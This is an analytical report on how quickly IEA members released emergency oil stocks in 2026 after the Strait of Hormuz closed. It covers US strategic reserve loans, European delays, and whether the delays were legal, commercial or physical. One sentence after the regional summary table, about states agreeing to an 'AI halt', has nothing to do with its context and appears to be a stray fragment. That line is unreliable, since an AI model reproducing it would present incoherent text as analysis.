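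## 2026: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

IEA members announced a release of 400 million barrels on 11 March 2026. Oil began to leave the American reserve nine days later, less than half the time it took in the American sales of 2005 and 2011. But by mid-November members had released only 349 million barrels, and their schedule for the rest ran to the end of February 2027, almost a year after the announcement.

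| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | −11 | War begins |
| 11 March | 0 | IEA announcement; US and Japanese pledges |
| 13 March | 2 | US requests bids for 86 mb |
| 15 March | 4 | IEA publishes regional volumes and start dates |
| 16 March | 5 | Planned start of Japan's release |
| 19 March | 8 | IEA publishes volumes by country |
| 20 March | 9 | First US contracts and first US delivery |
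| 9–18 July | 120–129 | Planned end of US deliveries |
| 31 July | 142 | Total reaches 300 mb |
| 2 October | 205 | G7 agreement on 100 mb |
| 15 October | 218 | Governing Board agrees to speed up the rest |
| 13 November | 247 | IEA reports 349 mb released |
| 28 February 2027 | 354 | Scheduled end |

### The decision and the first plans

The Strait of Hormuz carried about 20 mb/d in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The 400 mb equalled only 20 days of normal traffic, although it was more than twice the two releases of 2022 combined.

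Some governments had decided before the announcement. Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reported earlier that day that Japan would release its own oil whatever the others decided. The United States had asked for the joint release. In a statement reprinted in Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said President Donald Trump had authorised the release of 172 mb. Wright expected deliveries to begin the following week and take about 120 days.

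Four days later the IEA published a regional summary of the plans that governments had sent it:

| Region | Public stocks (mb) | Industry stocks (mb) | Other (mb) | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Oceania | 66.8 | 41.8 | – | Immediately |
| Americas | 172.2 | – | 23.6 | From the end of March |
| Europe | 32.7 | 74.8 | – | From the end of March |

The summary gave no end dates, and Wright's 120 days was the only clear estimate of how long a large contribution would take. If states agreed to an AI halt on such terms, none of them would have a deadline for carrying it out.

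### What each country offered

The IEA's country table of 19 March covers 30 of the 32 members. Switzerland and Slovakia are absent, although the decision was unanimous.

| Route | Countries | Volume (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Public stocks | United States, Germany, Hungary, Austria, Czech Republic, Ireland, New Zealand, Denmark, Estonia | 207.2 |
| Obligation cut | United Kingdom, Türkiye, Spain, Italy, Poland, Australia, Sweden, Portugal, Lithuania, Norway, Luxembourg | 64.8 |
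| Both | Japan | 79.8 |
| Extra production | Canada, Mexico | 27.5 |
| No details yet | South Korea, France, Netherlands, Greece, Finland, Belgium, Latvia | 46.9 |

The United States accounted for more than four-fifths of the total in the first row. The other countries that relied only on public stocks offered 35 mb, just over half as much as the countries that relied only on obligation cuts.

Of the 14 mb added since 15 March, about 10 mb came from European countries and 3.9 mb from Mexico's extra production. Some changes were small revisions. The United Kingdom, for example, first offered 13.5 mb, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026), and its figure in the table is 14.0 mb.

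The IEA's totals, 280 mb from public stocks and 119 mb from industry, must include provisional figures for the seven countries without details. Subtracting Japan, Australia and New Zealand from the Asia and Oceania totals in the regional summary leaves 11.2 mb of public stocks and 11.2 mb of industry stocks for South Korea. This exactly even split looks like a placeholder, and the IEA warned that the breakdown could change. Germany had chosen public stocks but had not yet said how much of its 19.5 mb would be crude and how much refined products.

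### National start dates

The IEA's three statements of March 2026 don't date the legal act in any country. The best available start dates for seven of the larger or better-documented contributors outside North America are these:

| Country | Pledge (mb) | Earliest start | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 79.8 | 16 March, as announced | Region almost finished by November |
| South Korea | 22.5 | "Immediately", in the regional plan | Region almost finished by November |
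| Australia | 4.8 | "Immediately", in the regional plan | Region almost finished by November |
| Germany | 19.5 | End of March, in the regional plan | Ministry working on approvals on 7 October |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | End of March, in the regional plan | No national figure from the IEA |
| France | 14.6 | End of March, in the regional plan | Diesel scheduled until the end of February 2027 |
| Spain | 11.6 | End of March, in the regional plan | 3.7 mb released by 15 October |

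These are plans, so they don't establish how late a country may have started. Japan's plan is the firmest because its government named a day, Monday 16 March. That day, Liberal.gr's *Πετρέλαιο* reported that oil from IEA members' stocks had already begun to flow in Asia. The Greek news site did not name a country, but Japan is the most likely source, since it had pledged almost three-quarters of the oil pledged by the region.

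If Japan did start on schedule, it made its first delivery in five days, the same time it took to lower its companies' obligation in 2005. The two times may not be quite comparable, because Japan's 2026 pledge combined 54 mb of state-owned crude with 25.8 mb of refined products from companies, and the companies' share could move sooner. A report that oil was "flowing" on day 5 doesn't show that any of the crude had left a government tank.

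It is less certain that South Korea started immediately, because on 19 March the government may not yet have decided whose oil it would use. Australia contributed only products that companies held, and we don't know when the obligation was cut, so we can't tell whether the companies had to wait two days or two weeks.

The region released most of its oil in the first three months. Oil & Gas Journal put the region's releases at 44 mb in May (about 1.4 mb/d), 8 mb in June and 4 mb in July. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May cites estimates that seaborne crude imports had fallen by 1.9 mb/d in Japan and 1 mb/d in South Korea between February and April. At its peak, the release may have replaced about half of what the two countries had lost. By November, the IEA's schedule for the remaining oil left only about 1 mb for countries outside Europe and the United States.

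### The American loans

The United States offered its oil as loans. On Friday 13 March, the Department of Energy asked companies to bid for 86 mb, half of the American pledge. It expected early deliveries by the end of the following week (Shakil and Pitas, 2026, *US says oil from strategic reserve to start reaching market next week*).

The Department met that target. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026) dates both the first contracts and the first shipments to 20 March. That was day 9, well within the 13 days the Department says it needs, and about ten days before the date the IEA had given for the Americas. As in 2005, the Department lent the oil, so the President did not have to make the formal finding that a sale requires. Companies had a week at most to prepare bids. The first oil moved on the day the Department announced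 the contracts, compared with five days after the announcement in 2011 and 23 days after it in the second sale of 2022.

But the U.S. Department of Energy lent only 45.2 of the 86 mb it offered in the first round, and it took almost another month to lend nearly the full amount. It lent 8.5 mb on 10 April, according to its *Energy Department Awards Contracts for 8.5 Million Barrels from SPR* (2026), and 26 mb a week later.

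| Contracts announced | Day | Volume (mb) | Running total (mb) | Delivered by then (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 9 | 45.2 | 45.2 | First oil |
| 10 April | 30 | 8.5 | 53.7 | – |
| 17 April | 37 | 26.0 | 79.7 | Just over 10 |
| 11 May | 61 | 53.3 | 133.0 | About 35 |

To deliver 172 mb in 120 days, the Department had to average 1.43 mb/d. At that rate, about 40 mb would have left the reserve by 17 April, four weeks after the first shipment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contracts from Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Advancing Emergency Exchange* (2026) puts the actual amount at just over 10 mb. Deliveries then rose to around 1 mb/d, but by 11 May the reserve had delivered less than half of the 75 mb the plan implied.

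By then companies had agreed to borrow 133 mb, but about 98 mb of it was still in the caverns, so a lack of contracts was no longer the problem. In March they promised to return 55 mb for the 45.2 mb they borrowed, a premium of 22 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) reports a premium of 28 percent for the May round. Companies evidently wanted the oil enough to accept a higher premium, although the increase could also reflect a longer loan.

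Deliveries halved from about 34 mb in June to 17 mb in July, when the 120 days ran out. The reserve's level gives a rough idea of how much was still undelivered. It held around 415 mb on 13 March, according to Rigzone's *IEA Expects Quick Release of Asia Pacific Oil Stocks*. In early October it held about 284 mb and would fall to about 243 mb once deliveries were complete, according to a summary of Fortune's reporting in UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market* (2026). If nothing else moved in or out, the United States had delivered 131 mb by then and had 41 mb left to deliver.

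IEA members released about 25 million barrels between the end of July and early October. Even if all of it was American, the United States must have delivered at least 106 million barrels by the end of July. So about two weeks after it had planned to finish, it had delivered between 62 and 76 percent of its pledge.

Under the IEA's November schedule, another 37 mb would leave the American reserve by the end of February 2027. That would be 345 days after the first shipment, nearly three times the 120 days Wright had announced.

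### The summer slowdown

The other members also slowed down. The IEA's monthly reports and statements give these totals (the average pace is approximate, because the agency's cut-off dates may be somewhat earlier than its publication dates):

| Date | Day | Released in total (mb) | Average pace since the previous row (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 63 | 164 | 2.6 |
| 30 June | 111 | 274 | 2.3 |
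| 31 July | 142 | 300 | 0.8 |
| 3 October | 206 | 325 | 0.4 |
| 15 October | 218 | 330 | 0.4 |
| 13 November | 247 | 349 | 0.7 |
| 28 February 2027 (scheduled) | 354 | about 420 | 0.7 |

Members released 41 percent of the announced 400 million barrels in the first two months, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. They released another 34 percent over the next two and a half months, and then took more than two months to release a further 6 percent.

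The percentage released by early October depends on which total is used. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes an IEA statement of 3 October that the 325 mb released was over 80 percent of the original pledge, meaning the 400 mb announced on 11 March. The 325 mb is 76 percent of the 426 mb in the country table, which includes about 28 mb of extra production, and 81 percent of the 399 mb from stocks alone.

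The choice also changed how much oil seemed outstanding. On 3 October members had released 325 mb, 75 mb short of the rounded March total of 400 mb. On 7 October the IEA still put releases at 325 mb but said that about 100 mb of the pledged oil had yet to reach the market. That larger shortfall fits the roughly 425 mb that countries had actually promised by then better than it fits the March total.

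By mid-November, countries had released 349 mb, 83 percent of the roughly 420 mb that the agency by then expected from stocks. That expected total had risen by 21 mb since March. The American contribution was still about 172 mb, so the increase must come from Europe or Asia.

Official stock levels confirm that much of the oil left storage. Government inventories in OECD countries fell by 163 mb between the start of the war and the end of May, according to IFRF's *IEA June 2026 Oil market report* (2026), a summary by a combustion research body. Daily rates reported by Oil & Gas Journal imply that government stocks supplied about 45 mb more in June and 23 mb in July. The total is about 231 mb, or 77 percent of the 300 mb that the IEA counted as released by the end of July. The other 69 mb or so presumably came from cuts to companies' stockholding obligations, and those figures may show what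 companies were allowed to release rather than what they released.

Japan and South Korea slowed down because crude supply improved after a temporary ceasefire between the United States and Iran let Gulf shipments resume in June. But disruption returned in July, and the world's observed oil stocks fell by 69 mb that month while members were cutting their releases. Nine-tenths of that fall was in oil aboard ships, and stocks on land fell by only 6 mb.

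By August the more serious shortage was in refined products, especially diesel. Most of the emergency oil that members still had to release was crude, which the IEA said would limit its usefulness. European governments and companies held stocks of refined products that could help.

### Spain, Germany, France and the United Kingdom

In March, European members had little reason to hurry. According to Rigzone, the European Commission said it saw no risk to supply security, and the EU's Oil Coordination Group, where member states discuss emergency stocks, welcomed the "voluntary nature and timing flexibility" of the IEA release. The group also asked for an assessment of how the release would affect supply security in the medium term. Governments that worried about a longer war could therefore delay releasing some of the oil they had pledged without breaking any agreement.

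Spain has taken the longest to release its pledged oil, as far as the published figures show. By 15 October, day 218, it had released 3.7 of the roughly 11.5 mb it had pledged, or 32 percent. Reuters' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026) reported that Spain would release another 4.4 mb in October alone, more than in the previous seven months. That would leave about 3.4 mb still to be released.

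Spanish law is unlikely to explain this, because in 2011 the cabinet approved the same kind of measure, an obligation cut, the day after the IEA announcement. A lack of storage or transport is also an unlikely cause, if the country could more than double its total within a month. Spain appears to have divided its release into instalments. Even the 3.7 mb may be only the amount companies were permitted to release.

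On 7 October, Germany's economy ministry said it was working to approve releases under the March plan, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). These releases were Germany's share of the volume members had agreed in March, with nothing added. The ministry may have needed a further ordinance before the stockholding agency could offer the outstanding barrels.

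The legal steps probably didn't cause the 210-day delay, since Germany appears to have completed the same steps by day 18 in 2011. If the ministry had wanted to release all 19.5 mb in the spring, it could presumably have obtained the approval then. The unfinished paperwork in October suggests that the government had not yet decided to release the rest.

France's part is harder to judge because the IEA had no breakdown in March of the 14.6 mb France pledged. By November, France and Germany were to provide nearly all of the diesel still to come, from government stocks, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية* (2026). They also had the largest shares of the 33 mb of all oil types that Europe had yet to release. Their remainder is large compared with the 34.1 mb they pledged together in March, even after allowing for what other European countries owed and any volumes the two had added since.

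The United Kingdom pledged almost as much as France, with 9.7 mb of products and 4.3 mb of crude, all by cutting the stocks that companies must hold. The IEA's regional totals don't show whether British companies then drew down their stocks. At least 85 percent of the oil left on the November schedule was to come from government stocks, so countries that depend on company stocks, like the United Kingdom, can have had little left to release by the IEA's count. That is only because the IEA counts permission to draw down stocks as a release.

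### The October agreements

High diesel prices led governments to reconsider the pace of the stock release. Diesel cost more than $6 a gallon in the United States, up from $3.60 a year earlier, and reached a record €2.24 a litre in Europe, according to The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026). Damage to refineries in Russia had added to the losses from the Gulf. Trump, who faced midterm elections on 3 November, threatened to stop American diesel exports unless European governments released more of their own diesel.

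On 2 October the G7, seven large industrial democracies that all belong to the IEA, agreed to release up to 100 mb of crude and diesel over four months. They promised a substantial amount of diesel within the first 20 days and said they would not restrict energy exports to one another. They didn't say whether the 100 mb was in addition to the March pledges.

The deal mostly did not add new oil. JPMorgan analysts concluded that the headline figure did not represent 100 million barrels of new oil. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that EU countries saw the deal as completing their March commitments. The European Commission insisted that releases stay within the volume approved in March, according to an analysis in Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026).

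IEA members then met twice, and on 7 October they supported finishing the release as soon as possible and giving priority to diesel. Four days later, after new attacks on energy facilities in Saudi Arabia, Executive Director Fatih Birol wrote to governments. He asked those with outstanding pledges to deliver them faster, and asked all members, including those that had already delivered, to consider releasing more diesel.

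The Governing Board met on 15 October and agreed to speed up the release of the remaining volumes, including more than 20 mb of diesel "as soon as possible". Members would still take national circumstances into account, according to UA.News' *IEA members to accelerate release of 100 million barrels of oil*. Reuters reported in Dnews' *Ο ΔΟΕ επισπεύδει την αποδέσμευση αποθεμάτων πετρελαίου* (2026) that France had proposed a larger release of 50 mb of diesel and 50 mb of crude, which EU governments had discussed before the meeting. The United States told the others that their plans did not go far enough.

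Later that month eleven European countries pledged to release 20.5 mb of diesel by the end of January. But in mid-November the IEA expected another 15 mb of diesel by the end of February, with 4 to 5 mb of it in January. If this was the same diesel, only about 5 mb had left the stocks since the Board's decision, although the G7's 20 days had ended on 22 October.

The effect on the overall pace was modest. Members released about 25 mb in the nine weeks before 3 October and 24 mb in the six weeks after it, so the daily rate rose by roughly half. The November schedule kept about the same pace as the weeks just before it. Al Bayan reported that the remaining 71 mb was nearly twice what members had released in September and October, but they also had nearly twice as long to release it. The planned pace, about 0.7 mb/d, was little more than a quarter of the pace in the spring.

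If members keep to the schedule, they will release about 95 mb between 3 October and the end of February. That is close to the G7's figure of up to 100 mb, but the release would finish nearly four weeks after the G7's four-month period ends. Before October, members had left the timing to market developments. The main achievement of the October meetings was to set dates and put diesel first. The total changed little.

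The schedule could slip again. Before it came out, the data company Kpler predicted that political interest would fade after the American elections and that some of the announced barrels would never reach the market. The 71 mb was still in storage on 13 November, so it is too early to treat the schedule as proof that Kpler was wrong, as Al Bayan's analysis does.

### Late or deliberately slow

The United States missed its own estimate by more than seven months. The first part of that delay was probably unintended, because in April the reserve was delivering far less than planned even though North Sea crude averaged $120 a barrel and the Department of Energy was advertising its "record speeds". It is less clear whether the delay from July was intended, because crude was easier to obtain by then and refiners had less need to borrow it from the reserve. The Department had also left itself room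 to wait by saying in its April and May contract announcements that it would "evaluate market conditions and operational capacity" as it worked towards the full pledge.

Japan and South Korea made a sensible choice in slowing down, because the region had released most of its oil while imports were short. Taking longer to finish did them no obvious harm.

European governments had set no finishing date, so until October they had no deadline of their own to miss. They also had some reason to save diesel for the winter. According to Al Bayan, the bank Morgan Stanley expected in August that European stocks would fall to 299 mb by November, the lowest for that time of year since 2015. But members still held more than 200 mb of diesel in public emergency stocks in October, when prices were at record levels in many countries. Releasing the promised 20 mb several months earlier would still have left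 most of that reserve.

The IEA seems to have expected a faster release. In May, when it forecast how far oil supply would fall short by September, it counted the whole 400 mb as available to fill the gap. The actual total at the start of October was 75 mb lower. On 15 October members agreed to move diesel as soon as possible, so a schedule that ran through January and February was also slow by their own standard.

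Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) reported that North Sea crude had fallen from $136 a barrel in early October to around $93 in November. The IEA expected global supply to exceed demand by 1.7 mb/d in the last quarter. More than half of the remaining emergency oil was American crude, which would reach refiners after the worst of the shortage. Diesel in Europe still cost 77 percent more than before the war, so the French and German stocks could help more. According to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), the IEA was counting on them as a "critical bridge" until refineries recovered.

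## How much of the delay was legal, commercial or physical

Legal delay was short in almost every country where its length is known. The US President had given the necessary order by the day of the IEA announcement in every release, and Japan in 2005 and Spain in 2011 needed six days at most. In the United States, tenders took more than half of the time before the first barrel moved. Most of the wait between contract and delivery came from delivery dates that the Department of Energy had chosen, rather than from physical limits. These conclusions rest heavily on the American record, because few other governments have published their dates.

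### The dates side by side

The table counts days from the IEA announcement that began each action. A question mark means that no date is known.

| Release | Legal act | Contract or permission | First delivery | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, sale, 2005 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 124 |
| Japan, obligation cut, 2005 | 5 | 5 | ? | ? |
| United States, sale, 2011 | 0 | 18 | 23 | 71 |
| Spain, obligation cut, 2011 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | ? | ? |
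| Japan, France, Italy and United Kingdom, obligation cuts, 2011 | by 18 | by 18 | ? | ? |
| Germany and South Korea, public stocks, 2011 | by 18 | ? | ? | ? |
| United States, sale, March 2022 | 0 | 15 | 15 to 31 | 91 |
| Australia, public stocks in Texas, March 2022 | 64 | 64 | 101 | 118 |
| United States, sales, April 2022 | −1 | 20 | 43 | 275 |
| Japan, both routes, April 2022 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
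| South Korea, public stocks, April 2022 | ? | ? | by 90 | by 274 |
| United States, loans, 2026 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 354 (scheduled) |
| Japan, both routes, 2026 | ? | ? | 5 (planned) | ? |
| Spain, obligation cut, 2026 | ? | by 218 | ? | after 218 |
| Germany, public stocks, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | 354 (scheduled) |
| France, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | 354 (scheduled) |
| United Kingdom, obligation cut, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

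Only the United States and Australia have an entry in every column. The gaps follow a pattern, so averages across countries would be meaningless. For countries that cut their companies' obligation, the best available date is when they gave permission, so the table shows their legal delay but not what companies did next. For Germany and France in 2026, the only available date is when they are due to finish.

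Australia's 64-day wait for a government order is the longest known wait for a legal act and the hardest to classify. No Australian oil could leave Texas without the order, so the wait counts as legal delay. But the order already named the buyers and volumes, so part of the 64 days must have been spent on commercial work that other governments do after the order. We don't know how much of the rest was deliberation.

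Even the short legal delays include some waiting that the law did not require. Japan's five-day delay in 2005, for example, included a weekend. Germany's approvals were still unfinished on day 210 of the 2026 action. Approval is formally a legal step, but the wait was probably a choice.

### Where the American days went

Four American releases have exact dates for every stage up to the first delivery. (The sale of March 2022 doesn't, because the first oil may have left at any time in a sixteen-day period.)

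| Release | Announcement to notice | Notice to contract | Contract to first delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 2011 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| April 2022 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| 2026 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All four | 6 | 53 | 40 | 99 |

None of the 99 days were spent waiting for the President. Strictly, the notice of sale could also count as a legal step, since the Department of Energy cannot take bids without one, but that would add only six days to the legal delay. The Department also needs no new regulation for an unusual sale, because its 2005 rule lets the Secretary of Energy change the terms in the notice itself.

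Congress achieved this by writing the emergency powers into law long before anyone needed them. The Department must notify Congress at least 14 days before testing its sales procedure, according to the statute as reproduced by OpenJurist, but this rule does not cover emergencies. If it did, every American release would have started two weeks later or required Congress to pass a waiver.

The 53 days between notice and contract are commercial, and this is the most reliable figure in the table because the Department published both dates each time. The classification is less certain for eleven of the days in 2011, which were spent on the buyers' letters of credit. The sales rules require these letters, so those days might be considered legal. They count as commercial here because the President had already authorised the release and the remaining risk was that a buyer might not pay.

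In 2005 the Department announced the winners on day 12, but it may have completed the contracts some days later, as it did in 2011. If so, part of the twelve-day wait for the first delivery should be counted as tender time.

Physical causes explain only part of the last interval, the 40 days between contract and first delivery. Of those days, 23 came from the sale of April 2022, for which the Department had scheduled deliveries to start in the middle of May. So at most 17 of the 99 days were spent on pumping, shipping and finding a slot in the pipeline. The true number is probably lower, because 12 of those 17 days came from 2005, when buyers arranged their own collection dates in the middle of a hurricane season. In 2026 the oil moved on the day of the award.

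### Ordinary sales as a comparison

Congress made the Department sell oil from the reserve every year from 2017 to 2023, mainly to raise money. These sales used the same storage sites as the emergency sales and had mostly the same buyers, but they were not urgent because the proceeds only had to reach the Treasury by the end of the fiscal year. The sales therefore show how long the procedure takes when staff follow their normal routine.

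In early 2021, for example, the Department of Energy gave companies 13 days to bid for 10.1 mb (*DOE Announces Notice of Sale of Crude Oil*, 2021). It announced the contracts nine days after bidding closed (Department of Energy, 2021). The table compares three such sales with the emergency rounds since 2011.

| Date of notice | Kind | Bids received | Days to bid | Days from bids to award | Total |
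|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2011 | Emergency sale | Over 90 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 11 February 2021 | Ordinary sale | 60 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| 17 December 2021 | Ordinary sale | 111 | ? | ? | 27 |
| 2 March 2022 | Emergency sale | 109 | ? | ? | 14 |
| 1 April 2022 | Emergency sale | 126 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| 13 February 2023 | Ordinary sale | 119 | ? | ? | 24 |
| 13 March 2026 | Emergency loan | ? | 4 | 3 | 7 |
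| 1 April 2026 | Emergency loan | ? | ? | ? | 9 |

The best comparison is between the sales of December 2021 and March 2022, which were less than three months apart. Fourteen companies submitted 111 bids in the ordinary December sale (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Contract Awards for Crude Oil Sales*, 2022), and thirteen submitted 109 in the emergency March sale. The Department took 27 days over the December sale and 14 over the March sale, although the March sale was larger. The 27 days included Christmas and New Year, so the other two ordinary sales are a fairer standard. The emergency sale was eight to ten days faster than those.

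The staff evidently worked faster in March 2022 because someone wanted the oil quickly. Neither the law nor the number of bids can explain the time saved. The Department took 22 days to handle 60 bids in 2021 and 20 days for 126 bids in April 2022. In April the staff spent nine days evaluating bids, the same as in the ordinary 2021 sale. The oil was not due to move until mid-May, so a faster award would not have moved it sooner.

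Emergencies had even less effect on the time between award and delivery. In the ordinary sales, the regular delivery period opened 19 to 27 days after the Department of Energy announced the contracts. The Department's *DOE Awards FY23 Congressionally Mandated Sale of Crude Oil* (2023), for example, is dated 9 March and gives 1 April as the start of deliveries. In the emergency sales of March and April 2022, the gaps were 16 and 24 days. The Department had shortened the tender in March but kept to its usual delivery calendar, in which periods generally start at the beginning or middle of a month.

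The seven days of March 2026 are harder to interpret, because the government was lending oil instead of selling it. The Department of Energy gave companies from Friday until the following Tuesday to bid (*Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange*, 2026), and chose the winners by the Friday after that. Four differences from an ordinary sale could each explain some of the speed.

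A company bidding for an oil loan offers to return extra barrels instead of paying money. The Department has to compare these premiums, but it does not risk selling public oil too cheaply when prices are volatile. In its 2005 sale, it rejected bids for 8.2 mb to protect taxpayers, and such decisions take time to make and defend.

Refiners and traders also needed crude more urgently than in 2021, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had just cut off a large part of the world's supply. This gave them a strong reason to prepare bids over a weekend. The officials running the tender were in a hurry too, because they had promised deliveries by the end of the week.

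The fourth difference is that companies took a smaller share of the oil on offer. All three ordinary sales sold out, but in March 2026 the Department placed only 45.2 of 86 mb. The Department of Energy's *Exchange of up to 86 Million Barrels of Crude Oil* (2026) shows that Shell, Trafigura and Marathon took almost three-quarters of the 45.2 mb. Four days may have been too short for smaller companies, but the offer was also more than three times the largest ordinary sale, and companies borrowed more oil than any of those sales offered. A longer tender might have placed more oil, or it might have shown that companies could not use 86 mb in one round.

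Later loan rounds suggest that the speed was not due to chance. On 1 April the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Initiates Additional Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange* (2026) offered 10 mb, and nine days later the Department had lent 8.5 mb of it. The loans after Hurricane Katrina were also quick, but the Department arranged them with individual refineries that had lost their supply. There was no emergency sale in 2026 that would have helped separate the effect of lending from that of urgency. On the existing evidence, urgency alone shortens an ordinary sale by about ten days, and lending may save up to another week.

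### The source of the 13-day figure

The Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts* repeats the official claim that oil can reach the market within 13 days of the President's decision. No emergency sale for an IEA action has been that quick. The fastest sale that can be dated exactly, in 1991, took 20 days.

GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), an audit of the reserve, traces the figure to the Department's own technical and performance criteria, last revised in November 2024. These require the reserve to start crude flowing within 13 days of a presidential decision and to reach its maximum rate within 15. The figure therefore began as an engineering standard for how quickly the contractor who runs the sites must have pumps, valves and crews ready. It doesn't guarantee that a buyer will have a contract, a letter of credit and a tanker by then.

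The reserve may well have met this standard every time. In 2011 the sites could have been ready on day 13 and still had no deliveries to make, because no company held a contract until day 18. In the public version, a standard for equipment becomes a promise about when oil will reach the market. A planner who used it would underestimate the total delay for a sale by a week or more, though it slightly overestimated the delay for the 2026 loans.

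### What the caverns and pipelines allow

Operators get oil out of a cavern by pumping river or lake water into the bottom. The water lifts the crude out through a well, and commercial pipelines or ships then carry it to refineries. A release therefore depends on water pumps, wells and oil pipelines, including equipment that the government does not own.

The Department designed the system to deliver 4.4 mb/d for up to 90 days. In December 2025 it estimated that it could manage 2.7 mb/d, or 61 percent of that. GAO gives the rates for each site, in million barrels a day:

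| Site | Design drawdown | Actual drawdown | Actual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayou Choctaw | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.445 |
| Bryan Mound | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.003 |
| Big Hill | 1.100 | 0 | 1.904, shared with West Hackberry |
| West Hackberry | 1.300 | 0.750 | 1.904, shared with Big Hill |
| Total | 4.415 | 2.700 | 3.352 |

The distribution figures cover the pipelines and terminals that take the oil away. Total distribution capacity exceeds the rate at which the reserve can pump oil, but the spare capacity is not at the sites that need it. Bryan Mound could pump 1.5 mb/d into a network with room for only 1.0 mb/d, because American oil producers had filled the nearby pipelines and refineries. Adding up the lower of the pumping and distribution figures at each site gives a practical limit of about 2.2 mb/d for the whole reserve.

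Big Hill was closed for construction at the time. It had reopened by 11 May 2026, when the Department included it in a round of loans. If the site returned to its full design rate, the limit rose to about 3.3 mb/d. Releasing 172 mb would then take at least 52 days of pumping, compared with 78 days without Big Hill.

The reserve actually released oil much more slowly, at about 9 mb a week in June, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US emergency stockpile dropping to critical levels, DOE continues to release crude*. That is 1.3 mb/d, around 60 percent of the lower limit.

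Age and heat may account for some of the difference. GAO found that most of the wells were far older than their design life of 20 to 30 years. At Big Hill, more than 70 percent had moderate or severe damage to their steel lining. A well at Bryan Mound broke without warning in May 2024, losing up to 400,000 barrels. Most caverns at West Hackberry have a single well, so a similar failure there would cut off all the oil in that cavern. Officials told the auditors they were holding the reserve together with "Band-Aids". The backlog of major repairs was about $230 million, while the Department had spent an average of $11 million a year on such repairs.

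Warm weather can also limit deliveries. Crude heats up underground and gives off toxic and flammable gas when it reaches the surface, so operators have to cool it or blend it with oil that has already lost its gas. The Department dismantled its only degassing plant after 2018 and dropped plans for a new one. Its specialists expect most crude at Bayou Choctaw to be undeliverable in the warm months until the site gets chillers, which are not yet funded. Companies borrowed 10 mb from that site in March 2026, and any of it not delivered by summer may have been stuck there. American deliveries halved in July, but no published figures link the drop to the heat.

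Later buyers also had to wait for earlier ones. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal DE-RP96-26PO00005*, a later request in the same series of loans, offered up to 40 mb and warned that capacity might be lower than its table showed because of earlier tenders. This delay is physical, but a government causes it by contracting for more oil than its docks can handle in a month.

Physical limits therefore hardly delay the first delivery, but they delay completion considerably. They still don't explain most of the length of the 2026 schedule. If the reserve had started on day 9 and pumped at the lower limit, it could have delivered its whole pledge by about day 87, but the schedule ran to day 354.

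### Whether company stocks are faster

The IEA called industry stocks "very rapidly available" and said the advantage of public stocks was a "very visible response". Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. Diesel in a company's own terminal does not have to be pumped from a cavern or sold by tender, so there is almost no physical delay in releasing it.

The legal step is quick as well. The date a government cuts companies' stockholding obligation is best compared with the date of a contract for public oil, since each is the day a company may take the barrels. Japan reached this point on day 5 in 2005, a week before the United States. In 2011, Spain reached it between day 1 and day 6, and the United States on day 18. By this measure, company stocks were available one to two and a half weeks before public stocks.

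An American buyer in 2011 had put up a bank guarantee and would have lost money by not collecting the oil, whereas a Spanish wholesaler could leave its tanks full under the new rule.

A cut in the minimum stocks companies must hold also changes little if they already hold more than the old minimum, as they did in 2011. If their stocks then fall below the old minimum, the cut has certainly had an effect, because the companies would otherwise have broken the law.

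The best evidence that companies used the cuts is the low level of emergency stocks in Italy, Austria and Ireland in June 2022. Those figures include oil that agencies held, and they don't show in which week the stocks fell, so they aren't evidence that companies used the cuts quickly.

The plans for 2026 count against the IEA's claim that obligated industry stocks move faster than public stocks. In the regional summary, obligated industry stocks made up 70 percent of Europe's offer and none of the Americas', so Europe should have started first if the claim were right. The IEA instead gave the end of March as the starting date for both regions, and American public crude moved earlier, on 20 March. Spain, which relied wholly on cutting the obligation, had released a third of its pledge after seven months. That figure probably counts the releases Spain permitted, in which case even granting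 permission was slow.

Comparing Japan's two release routes could resolve much of this question. In 2026 Japan promised both state-owned crude and company stocks, under one ministry and in one market, so the comparison would avoid the differences between countries that confound every other one. But separate delivery figures for the two are not available.

When a government cuts companies' stockholding obligations, the companies can quickly use the oil this frees. Drivers and refiners elsewhere get it only if the companies choose to sell rather than wait, and the government cannot set the date of sale.

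### Laws that govern physical steps

Some delays fall into two categories. The best-known example comes from the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves cargo moving between two American ports for ships built in the US and owned and crewed by Americans. Few tankers qualify, so a New Jersey refinery that buys crude from the Texas caverns may have no ship to fetch it, even if empty foreign tankers are waiting off the coast. The delay would look physical in the delivery records, but the government could end it by waiving the law.

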